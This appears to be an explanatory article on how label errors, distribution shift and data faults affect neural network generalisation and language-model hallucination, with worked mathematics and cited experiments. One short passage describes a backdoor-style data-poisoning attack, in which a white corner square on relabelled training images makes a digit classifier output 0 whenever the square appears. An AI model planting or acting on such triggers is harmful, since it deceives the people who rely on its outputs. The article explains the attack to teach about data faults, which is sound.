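# Training data quality, neural network generalisation and confidence in deployed systems

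## What neural networks learn from data and what generalisation means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets these values. It works through a collection of examples, each paired with an answer, and adjusts the values little by little until the function's outputs resemble the answers. People then apply the finished function to new inputs, such as an X-ray or a question typed to a chatbot. How far they can trust the result depends on the quality of the examples and on generalisation, which is how well a trained model does on inputs that were not in its training data.

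### One digit, one label, one gradient step

Handwritten digits are a convenient small case. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 images of single digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so to a computer it is a list of 784 brightness values. That list and its label, a whole number from 0 to 9, make up one example.

The simplest network for the job computes ten scores, one for each digit. Each score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values plus a constant, which comes to 7,850 adjustable values in all (ten times 784, plus ten). These are the network's parameters. Bigger networks put further layers of sums between the pixels and the scores, but they learn in the same way. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$ into probabilities that add up to one:

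$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A loss function measures how bad the network's output is. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the recorded label (the answer attached to the example in the dataset) and $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that label. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

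Calculus gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. With cross-entropy, the rate for the score of digit $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded digit and 0 for the other nine. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually with the gradient averaged over a small batch of examples.

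Suppose an image shows a nine, as its writer intended, but is labelled 4. The network, already partly trained, gives nine a probability of 0.90 and four a probability of 0.05. The training program computes the loss from the recorded label as $-\ln 0.05$, about 3.0, whereas the loss against the true answer would be $-\ln 0.90$, about 0.1. The gradient is $0.05 - 1 = -0.95$ for the score of four and $+0.90$ for the score of nine, so the training step moves the network away from the correct answer. It raises the score of four and lowers the score of nine, both on this image and on others with ink in the same places. The step is also large, because the gradient grows as the probability given to the recorded label falls.

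Textbooks tend to blur the difference between an image's true class and its recorded label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* puts the 1 at the coordinate of "the true class", and LibreTexts' *Learning with gradient descent* introduces the MNIST images as coming with "their correct classifications". This shorthand is harmless for most of the images, but the formula uses only the label in the file, even when that label is wrong.

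The labels in a dataset such as MNIST are the result of clerical work. MNIST draws on a collection from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked Census Bureau employees and high-school students to fill in forms. Wilkinson, Garris and Geist (1992) describe the labelling in *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training*. One laboratory worker spent about six months checking the census employees' characters one by one. For the students' characters, NIST used a recognition program whose labels would have been about 90% correct on their own, and had people check them. A checker looked at a screen of up to 1,024 images that the program had put in the same class and marked the ones that did not belong.

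Someone has to decide what counts as the correct label for a handwritten digit, because the digit the writer meant can differ from the one a reader sees. Wilkinson and his co-workers show four handwritten shapes that together could pass for all ten digits; one could equally be a 4 or a 9.

Language models learn by the same method on a far larger scale. In pretraining, a program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The label is the token that did come next in the document, so imitating the document well lowers the loss, whether or not the document is accurate. Fine-tuning usually continues with the same loss on a smaller set of prompts and sample answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the gradient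 steps make highly rewarded answers more probable. When the scorer is an automatic checker that compares answers with a recorded answer or test, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a correct solution to a maths problem gets no reward if the answer key has a misprint.

### Training error, test error and distribution shift

The training error of a digit classifier is the share of training images on which its top-scoring digit differs from the recorded label. More generally it is an average over the $n$ training examples, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* writes as

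$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l\big(x_i, y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

with $f$ for the network and $l$ for the loss (or for a plain count of mistakes). What people want to know is the generalisation error, $R = E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[l(x, y, f(x))\big]$, the average over everything that the source $P$ of the examples could ever produce. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody has $P$ written down. Test error stands in for it: the same average, taken over examples that the training program never used.

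Test error can stand in for error on new data because the network is fixed before the test begins. Measuring its error on fresh examples is then no harder in principle than estimating the share of faulty bolts in a factory from a random handful. Training error isn't a reliable estimate, because the training program adjusted the parameters to fit the same examples. The textbook compares this to a student who memorises past exam papers and gets full marks on a repeated question, but cannot answer a new one.

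All this assumes that the training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same source. NIST had intended census employees' digits for training and students' digits for testing, but the employees wrote much more neatly. To meet the assumption in MNIST, LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups in both sets. They also put each writer's digits in only one set, since a person's sevens resemble each other. They list test errors of 12.0% for a linear classifier, 0.95% for an early convolutional network (a design that applies the same small filters all over the image) and 0.23% for a committee of 35 such networks. These figures, too, count disagreements with the recorded labels, so some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels.

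A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. NIST's original division of the digits contained one, which Grother (1993) measured in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*. When trained on census employees' digits, his classifier misread 1.7% of digits from other census employees and 6.8% of the students' digits. When trained on students' digits, it did about equally well on both groups, misreading 3.8% of other students' digits and 3.5% of the employees'. Grother interprets this as a sign that the students' writing included roughly the range of shapes found among the employees, and a good deal more. His classifier compares new images with stored ones and does not learn by gradient steps, but entrants to a 1992 NIST contest who had trained their own systems on the census digits alone generally saw the same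 drop in accuracy on the students' digits.

Shifts come in several forms. The inputs may change, as they did for Grother. The answers may change in frequency, since zeros are more common in prices than in birth years. The meaning of a label may also change, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls concept shift. For example, a stroke with a long flag at the top is a one in much of Europe and can pass for a seven in the United States. Sometimes the task differs from the one in the test. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, a 2025 benchmark paper, reports that classifiers with good results on isolated digits may do poorly on whole numbers. This is partly because every digit in a number must be right. A classifier that reads single digits with 99% accuracy, and makes its mistakes independently, gets only about 95% of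 five-digit postcodes entirely right.

### Kinds of fault in data

A wrong label is a random error when it occurs independently of the example's content. The people who filled in NIST's forms copied printed strings of characters, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that they sometimes swapped two characters. Labels taken from the printed string would then have been wrong for both images, whatever the images looked like. This was one reason for having people check the labels.

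The checking could also introduce errors. On a screen full of fours, a checker may accept a nine as a four even though they would have recognised it on its own. These mistakes would mostly affect nines with an open top, which makes them systematic errors. Such errors are wrong labels that recur for a recognisable kind of example, so a model can learn them as a rule. Wilkinson and his co-workers thought their labels probably contained ambiguities of this sort but did not test for them. Social habits can also cause systematic errors. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the example of photographs of women in lab coats, which annotators may label "nurse" more often than "doctor" or "chemist".

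A dataset can have every label right and still lack some kinds of case. The students wrote European-style sevens, with a bar through the stem, far more often than the census employees did, so a system trained only on the employees' digits had few examples of them to learn from.

Shortcuts are harder to spot because the usual measures don't reveal them. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no lasting connection with the task. For example, images of tuberculosis often come from less-developed countries, where hospitals have older scanners that leave a signature in the image. According to Communications of the ACM, networks learn to associate this signature with the disease. The signature can't help them distinguish sick patients from healthy ones in a hospital that X-rays both on the same machine.

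Duplicates shared by the training and test sets can inflate the test score, because a network can classify them from memory. Grother describes the extreme case, a database with a complete copy of itself attached. A program that only looks up the most similar stored image could score perfectly on it. MNIST does not have this problem. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) retraced how MNIST was built and found three duplicate digits in the whole NIST collection. Only one was in the part used for MNIST, and MNIST's makers had already removed it.

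Finally, somebody may tamper with the data. NIST saw a mild form of this when some people deliberately wrote wrong or ambiguous characters. An attacker could do more harm by adding a small white square to the corner of a few hundred training images and labelling them all 0. The aim would be a network that classifies ordinary digits normally but outputs 0 whenever the square appears.

### "Garbage in, garbage out"

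The phrase "garbage in, garbage out", the traditional summary of what bad data does to a computer, is older than practical neural networks. Its earliest known printed use is in the *Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957, reproduced in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022). The article lists the phrase among the new terms of US Army mathematicians and quotes a programmer, William Mellin, who was referring more to sloppy programming than to faulty data. By October 1961 another newspaper was applying it to the information fed into a machine at a naval supply centre. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, believed that he had coined the phrase in 1958 or 1959. As Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* points out, the 1957 article rules that out, and Mellin did not claim to have coined it, so its author remains unknown.

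The idea goes back at least to Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating engines, who recalled in an 1864 memoir that people had twice asked him whether a machine given wrong figures would produce right answers. He could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question. The Jargon File's *GIGO* records a later variant, "garbage in, gospel out", which mocks people who believe whatever a computer prints.

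The slogan is exact for Babbage's engine or a payroll program, because one mistyped wage produces one wrong payslip. It fits a neural network less well because all 60,000 labels affect the same parameters. A single wrong label may have no visible effect among thousands of good ones, while a consistent mistake about a small group can affect how the network handles every similar input it later receives.

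### Two claims and what would count against them

A common claim is that neural networks do not correct poor data by themselves, that is, when nobody supplies verified labels, a second dataset or a description of how the errors arose. In *The Perils of Ignoring Data Suitability*, Swingler argues for a strong version of this claim. He writes that neural networks, more than most methods, "cannot compensate for unsuitable data", and that even an expert user cannot make up for it. This is a position paper whose newest references are from 2010, and it is based on a survey of textbooks and software, without an experiment.

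An experiment could refute him fairly easily. Researchers could train a network only on data in which 80% of the labels are right, then score it against labels that experts have verified. If it gets more than 80% right on the same kind of images, it has in some sense improved on its data. That result would not refute the narrower claim that a network cannot undo errors that follow a rule it can learn. Refuting that claim would require a network that trained on data in which every open-topped nine was labelled a four, and still answered "nine" without outside help. The verified labels matter a great deal here because a test set with the same fault would count the wrong answer as correct.

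A network can pass tests without anyone understanding why it generalises. A test result measures one network's performance on one source of examples. Understanding would mean being able to use the data, the network's design and the training procedure to predict the network's error beforehand and name the changes of input that would raise it. Researchers can measure deep networks' errors far better than they can explain them. Deep networks are flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, so a low training error is little evidence that they will generalise, and Dive into Deep Learning concludes that developers must rely on held-out data "to certify generalization after the fact". Some theorems limit the error on new data, but Google's *peril of overfitting*, a page from its machine-learning course, says they can be difficult to apply in practice. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, told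 Communications of the ACM that networks find whatever features maximise accuracy on the dataset and that "we don't understand what features they use".

A theory that closely predicted a full-sized network's error on new data from only the training set and training procedure would do much to close this gap. The distinction could also turn out to matter little in practice. If networks that passed a test on one source reliably did as well on others, few users would have reason to ask for an explanation. Grother's census-trained classifier had an error rate of 1.7% on one group of writers and 6.8% on the other, which is small, early evidence that networks do not reliably do this.

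## The mathematics of learning from faulty data

A short calculation predicts how a network trained on labels that are 80% correct would score against verified labels. The calculation uses the cross-entropy loss and a description of how the wrong labels arose. The score depends less on the number of wrong labels than on how they are spread over the inputs.

### The minimum of cross-entropy

Take one input, such as a particular image of a nine, and suppose that the dataset contains very many copies of it. Let $r_k$ be the share of copies whose recorded label is $k$. If the network gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, its average loss on the copies is

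$$L(p) = -\sum_k r_k \ln p_k$$

Averaging the single-example gradient, $p_k - y_k$, over the copies gives $p_k - r_k$, which vanishes only when the network's probabilities equal the shares of the recorded labels. That point is the minimum, because any other choice of $p$ gives

$$L(p) - L(r) = \sum_k r_k \ln\frac{r_k}{p_k} > 0$$

The inequality follows from substituting $t = p_k/r_k$ into $\ln t < t - 1$, which holds for every positive $t$ except 1. A network that minimises cross-entropy therefore outputs the probability of each recorded label given the input, whether or not the recorded labels are correct.

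The result assumes a network flexible enough to output the right probabilities for every input, a training procedure that reaches the minimum loss, and enough data for each input's label proportions in the dataset to match those in the source. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a real image usually appears once, with one label. A very flexible network can then lower its training loss by giving that label a probability near one, even if the label is wrong. The analysis below describes the ideal network, and experiments are needed to find out how closely real networks resemble it.

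### Scattered errors and concentrated errors

Suppose we change 40% of the labels in a dataset of digit images, each to a different digit chosen at random. An image that is clearly a nine then has a 60% chance of being labelled 9 and about a 4.4% chance (40% divided by nine) of being given each of the other labels. The ideal network learns exactly these probabilities. Nine is still its top prediction by a wide margin, so it classifies every clear image correctly even though 40% of its training labels were wrong. But its confidence is too low, because it gives nine a probability of 60% when the correct figure is 100%.

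With $K$ classes and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels moved at random, the true label keeps $1-\varepsilon$ and each rival gets $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. The true label stays on top as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, ran a simulation on MNIST in which a small convolutional network's accuracy collapsed at about the predicted 90%. So Swingler's strong claim fails on paper when the errors are random: from labels that are 80% right, the ideal network learns to get every clear image right.

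Suppose now that the errors all fall on one recognisable kind of image, so that 60% of the open-topped nines are labelled 4 and every other label is correct. The ideal network gives these images a probability of 0.60 for four and 0.40 for nine, so it misreads all of them. If only 40% were labelled 4, it would read all of them correctly. When open-topped nines make up 1% of the images, the network is therefore wrong on 1% of images if 0.6% of the labels are wrong, which is worse than the data, but makes no mistakes if 0.4% are wrong.

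All this depends on the network being able to distinguish the mislabelled kind of example from the rest. Suppose open-topped nines are a tenth of all nines and the network cannot tell them apart from the others. Only 6% of all nines are then labelled 4, so the network's top prediction for them is still nine. A more capable network that can separate the two shapes learns to predict 4 for the open-topped ones.

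Zhu and colleagues prove that if every input has one certain true class, label errors leave the best top prediction unchanged exactly when the true label remains the most common recorded label for every kind of input. Errors change the top prediction more easily when inputs are ambiguous. For example, if a shape is a four 52% of the time and a nine 48% of the time, and a tenth of the fours are labelled 9 while the nines are labelled correctly, the recorded labels are 46.8% four and 53.2% nine, so the top prediction changes to nine. Only errors that spread evenly over all the other classes, at a rate below the threshold, leave the top prediction unchanged for every possible source of data.

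### The price of random errors

Harmless in the limit still means expensive. Code two classes as $+1$ and $-1$, and flip each label with probability $q$. If the average true label at some input is $m$, the average recorded label is

$$(1-q)\,m + q\,(-m) = (1-2q)\,m$$

The signal that the training program has to detect shrinks to $1-2q$ times its original size, while individual labels vary about as much as before. The standard error of an average over $n$ labels falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making up for the weaker signal takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many labels. This is about 1.6 times as many at $q = 0.1$, about 2.8 times at $q = 0.2$, and 25 times at $q = 0.4$. At $q = 0.4$, 60,000 labels are therefore about as informative as 2,400 clean ones.

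The formula assumes that the flips are independent and equally frequent in both classes. It also assumes inputs whose true labels are split fairly evenly between the classes, so that clean labels vary too. Noisy labels compare even less well with clean ones when an image is unmistakable, because one clean label is enough to identify its class, whereas at $q = 0.4$ a majority vote needs around 130 noisy labels to be right 99% of the time.

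Zhu and colleagues turn this into a limit on every training method. Their central quantity, the relative signal strength, compares how far the top class leads its rivals in the recorded labels with how far it leads in the true ones. For a certain nine whose recorded labels split 60%, 30% and 10%, with nine on top, it is 0.3, the lead over the nearest rival. It is zero wherever the most common recorded label is wrong. With symmetric flips between two classes, it equals $1-2q$. Suppose that this strength exceeds some value $\kappa$ on all but a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. Then for any training method there is a problem fitting that description on which its expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least

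$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon + \frac{c}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $c$ is a constant. More data shrinks the second term, and setting $\kappa = 1-2q$ gives the same factor of 25. No amount of data shrinks the first term.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that plain training, which ignores the errors and picks the function that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels, nearly reaches this limit. A more sophisticated method can therefore gain little in the worst case without further assumptions about the errors. This result is less reassuring for deep networks, because the second term in the guarantee for plain training also grows with the flexibility of the family of functions. They acknowledge that specialised methods often beat plain training of a large network on faulty labels.

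In practice, the size of $\epsilon$ depends on how people make mistakes. CIFAR-10N contains crowd workers' labels for small photographs in ten classes, and in its worst set of labels, 40.21% are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that an image's most common label is wrong for no more than about 4% of the images. They call this a conjecture because it relies on probabilities from fitted models, but it suggests that most of these errors were spread thinly enough for a network to average them out.

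### Two worlds with the same dataset

A network cannot detect a concentrated error from the labels alone, however it analyses them, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, every writer of an open-topped shape meant a nine, but careless clerks recorded 60% of these shapes as fours. In the second, 60% of the writers meant a four and 40% meant a nine, and careful clerks copied the right answer each time from the printed string on the form. Both cases produce the same images with the same labels in the same proportions, but the best answer for an open-topped shape is nine in the first case and four in the second.

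A training program receives only the dataset, so if two possible worlds would produce the same dataset, it produces the same network in both (or the same odds of each possible network, if it uses random numbers). When the best answer differs between the two worlds, the network must give an inferior answer in at least one of them. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. This argument supports the narrower claim that a network can't undo errors that follow a rule it can learn, although it may still give the right answer by luck or because its built-in tendencies happen to suit the world it is in.

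Sometimes the ambiguity affects only the confidence in the most likely class. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example in which the recorded labels for an image split 25%, 45% and 30% among three classes. One pattern of labelling errors gives the second class a 59% probability of being the true one, while another pattern that fits the labels equally well gives it 70%.

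The images can supply some of the missing information, given an assumption about how they arise. In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) assume that the true class is a cause of the image's appearance, so that clusters of similar images tend to share a class. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, with 45% of labels wrong in a way that depended on position, their method recovered both crescents and two earlier methods did not. The method would help with open-topped nines only if they clustered with the other nines, and in the careful clerks' world the same clustering would cause errors.

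### Correcting the loss

If somebody knows how the labels went wrong, the picture changes. The noise transition matrix $T$ lists the probability of each recorded label for each true class:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded label } j \mid \text{true class } i)$$

In the most general case, every input has its own matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ is recorded as class $j$. The simpler class-dependent model uses one matrix for all inputs. If an input has probability $\pi_i$ of belonging to class $i$, its recorded label is $j$ with probability $r_j = \sum_i T_{ij}\pi_i$. When $T$ is invertible, its inverse recovers the true probabilities from the recorded ones.

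Suppose clerks record 10% of fours as nines and 30% of nines as fours. For some ambiguous shape, 54% of the recorded labels are 4. If $\pi_4$ is the probability that the shape is really a four, then $0.54 = 0.9\,\pi_4 + 0.3\,(1-\pi_4)$, which gives $\pi_4 = 0.4$. The shape is a nine 60% of the time, even though most of its labels are 4.

The same inversion can go into the training loss. Natarajan and colleagues published such a correction for two classes in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended the approach to deep networks with many classes in 2017. For two classes with a flip rate of 0.4, the inverse matrix has entries of 3 and −2. If $a$ is the loss against the recorded label and $b$ the loss against the other label, the training program uses $3a - 2b$ in place of $a$. To check this, let $A$ be the loss against the true label and $B$ the loss against the wrong one. The recorded label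 is right 60% of the time, so the average is

$$0.6\,(3A - 2B) + 0.4\,(3B - 2A) = A$$

On average, the program trains on the loss it would have computed from clean labels.

A second version keeps the loss function unchanged but multiplies the network's output by $T$ before comparing it with the recorded label, which gives the loss $-\ln \sum_i T_{iy}\,p_i$. The derivation at the start shows that this is smallest when $\sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i = r_j$, and if $T$ has an inverse, only $p = \pi$ satisfies that equation. The network's output before the multiplication then estimates the probability of the true class. The same algebra can correct the rewards from an unreliable checker in RLVR when the checker's error rates are known.

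Neither version recovers the lost signal. The weights of 3 and −2 increase the spread of individual losses, and the data requirement from the previous calculation still applies. At a flip rate of one half, the matrix has no inverse, so no correction is possible.

### Where the matrix can come from

Experts can estimate the matrix by verifying some examples and counting how often each true class received each label. Checking 100 open-topped nines would give the mislabelled share to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish 60% from 40%. But if these images are 1% of the dataset, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them, so the checker has to either suspect open-topped nines beforehand or check a great many images.

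*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several alternatives to a verified sample. A common one uses anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class. For an unmistakable nine, $\pi$ is 1 for nine and 0 for every other class, so the recorded labels of such images give the matrix's whole row for nines. This works only if clerks mislabel unmistakable nines as often as open-topped ones, which they surely do not. Yao and colleagues point out that assumptions of this kind are hard to verify from the faulty data alone.

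When every input may have its own matrix, the problem has far too many unknowns. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, reduce the number by assuming that similar images have similar matrices, since people tend to make the same mistake on images that look alike. The assumption is plausible, but it holds equally well for the careless and the careful clerks, so it cannot separate them. The method first picks out examples whose labels look reliable, using a procedure from Yang and colleagues that requires a known upper limit on the error rate.

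Having several people label each example provides another source of information. Liu, Cheng and Zhang proved in 2022 that three independent and informative labels per example are enough to identify the matrix, but two are not; *InstanT* (2023) reproduces their proof. With two classes, there are three unknowns: the share of examples in the first class and the error rate for each class. Two labels made in the same way provide only two independent equations, one from how often a single label names the first class and one from how often both do. A third label provides the third equation needed to solve for the unknowns.

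Researchers disagree about how many labels per example are required when there are more than two classes. Nguyen and colleagues put the number at $2C-1$ for $C$ classes, which is 3 for two classes and 19 for ten digits. Liu, Cheng and Zhang reach a different number because they assume that no class's pattern of recorded labels is a mixture of the other classes' patterns. Nguyen and colleagues consider this assumption hard to translate into a property of actual annotators.

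Repeated labels distinguish careful clerks from careless ones, provided that the careless clerks make their mistakes independently. Two careless clerks, each writing 4 with probability 0.6, would agree on only 52% of the open-topped shapes ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), whereas two careful clerks would always agree. But if the careless clerks share a habit, such as reading any gap above a certain width as a four, they agree just as often as the careful ones. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, prove a version of this for pictures with several labels each, such as "sea" and "dolphin". Three labels identify the noise transition matrix if and only if two of them are independent given the true value of the third.

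These theorems identify the matrix only up to a renaming of the classes. A set of shapes that are all nines, which independent clerks call four 60% of the time, yields the same labels as a set of shapes that are all fours, which clerks call nine 40% of the time. Adding clerks doesn't help distinguish the two cases. Assuming that clerks are usually right does, but it leads to the wrong conclusion that the nines are fours. If most annotators misread a recognisable kind of case, somebody with a better source of truth has to correct the labels.

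### Cases that the data does not contain

Even flawless labels give no direct information about inputs outside the dataset. The best-known statement of this point is a no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. If there are two classes, then for any input outside the training set, half of all possible labellings of the unseen inputs put it in one class and half put it in the other. So if all labellings are equally likely, every learning method is right half the time on unseen inputs, on average, however well it fits the training set. With three unseen images, for example, there are eight possible labellings, and any set of three guesses gets an average of 1.5 right across them.

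The theorem is correct, but its assumption is far from true for handwriting. Most of those labellings are absurd because changing a single pixel can change a digit's class. Real digits vary smoothly, so a method that prefers smooth functions does far better than chance. A preference among functions that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias. The data alone still never determines the answers to new inputs. A system trained only on the census employees' digits reads a barred seven correctly if its inductive bias leads it to treat the bar as a minor detail, but otherwise it may not.

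For some kinds of fact, though, the assumption is close to true. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help you guess the next person's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that language models would produce false statements even if their training text contained no errors. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text either gives that answer or contains a statement such as "I don't know".

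The first step is to estimate how much the text leaves out. If we remove one birthday statement at random from a collection of $N$, the remaining statements never mention that person exactly when the person appeared only once. So the share of statements about people mentioned once estimates the chance that a new statement would be about someone absent from the text. This estimator goes back to Alan Turing. The model's errors fall on the absent people. It may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, which are used only to estimate how much is missing.

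The second step concerns how often the model ventures an answer. Cross-entropy rewards matching the text, and if writers state birthdays confidently, a model that fits the text will state them about as often. For an absent person it can do no better than a guess, which is right one time in 365. With $s$ for the share of statements whose subject appears once and $m$ for the smallest number of wrong answers to a question, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

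$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers it rates above a certain threshold and the share of the training source those answers make up. If this gap were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, so training on cross-entropy tends to close it. With $s = 0.20$, $m = 364$ and a hundred million statements, the bound is about 18% minus $\delta$. With only ten thousand statements, the third term alone is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

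Some of the assumptions may lead the result to underestimate error rates, because real text contains errors that a model may repeat and states each fact in many ways. The requirement that facts be arbitrary limits the result more. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which presents an earlier version without prompts or expressions of ignorance, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. References to books and articles tend to appear more than once, yet invented references have been among the most notorious errors, so they must have some other cause. One possible cause is a model poorly suited to the task. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, reliably counted one.

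Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They used 10,000 film records as training data, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration. The direction of the results agrees with the theory, but bigram models are much simpler than modern language models. Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers, the usual design for language models. They report that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, to make the model deliberately overconfident in them, cut false statements by up to 40%. The article's listed reviewers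 have the same initials and affiliations as Kalai and Vempala, so this was not a fully independent check.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that miscalibration by itself does not prevent a model from producing false statements. In the earlier framework, any model that gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data produces false ones with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among possible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned addition can identify which unseen statements are true.

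A model can still avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and nothing in the theorem prevents it from learning to do so after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues state that such errors are inevitable only for base models, the direct product of pretraining. They blame the errors' persistence largely on how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so the expected score for guessing is always at least as high as for saying "I don't know". They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and telling the model about the penalty. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

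## Experiments with wrong labels in image classifiers

The calculations above describe an ideal network, but a real one may memorise each image's label. Several groups have deliberately corrupted labels to find out how much real networks memorise.

### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in a training set with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck. Each image kept its random label throughout training, so the networks could fit the labels only by memorising them. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings as for the true labels. The table gives their results without regularisation, which is explained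 below.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

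All four networks fitted at least 99% of the random labels but did no better on the test images than guessing, which gets 10% right. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

Regularisation is the general name for measures that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely, and many people credited it with preventing memorisation. Zhang and colleagues switched three such measures on and off: weight decay, which penalises large parameters; dropout, which disables random parts of the network at each step; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, for instance cropped ones. With true labels, weight decay and random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from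 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, all three together raised it from 59.80% to 77.84%, and augmentation alone reached 72.95%. So regularisation helps, but the networks generalise fairly well without it. It doesn't reliably stop memorisation either, since the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels with dropout and weight decay on. (The small AlexNet was an exception: with weight decay, it failed to fit them.)

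When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set. Test error rose steadily with the share of randomised labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports results for plain training of ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network. The network's test accuracy was 87% with 20% of the labels randomised, 82% with 40%, 74% with 60% and 54% with 80%. The 87% result refutes Swingler's strong claim, at least for random errors, because only about 80% of the training labels were right.

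The random-label experiment measures capacity, meaning how many different labellings a network can fit. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer needs only $2n + d$ parameters to produce any chosen outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction first projects the inputs onto a line, using $d$ numbers for the direction, so that they fall at separate points. It then places a hidden unit just before each point. Each unit outputs zero to the left of its position and a rising value to the right. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so its weight sets the output there. The second unit's weight sets the output at the second point without changing the first, and so on along the line. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 parameters, less than a tenth of the smallest network in the table.

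None of this explains why the same networks do well when the labels are true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could only reach simple functions, random labels would have caused a high training error, which they did not. The experiment therefore undermines several classical guarantees by ruling out limited capacity as the reason for good generalisation, but it does not supply another reason. It also does not show that networks memorise real data in the way they memorise random labels.

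### Accurate classifiers from mostly random labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, got results that seem to contradict these. They kept every correctly labelled image and added a fixed number of randomly labelled ones for each. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of MNIST's test digits correctly. With ten, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five, an 18-layer network had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet's test images.

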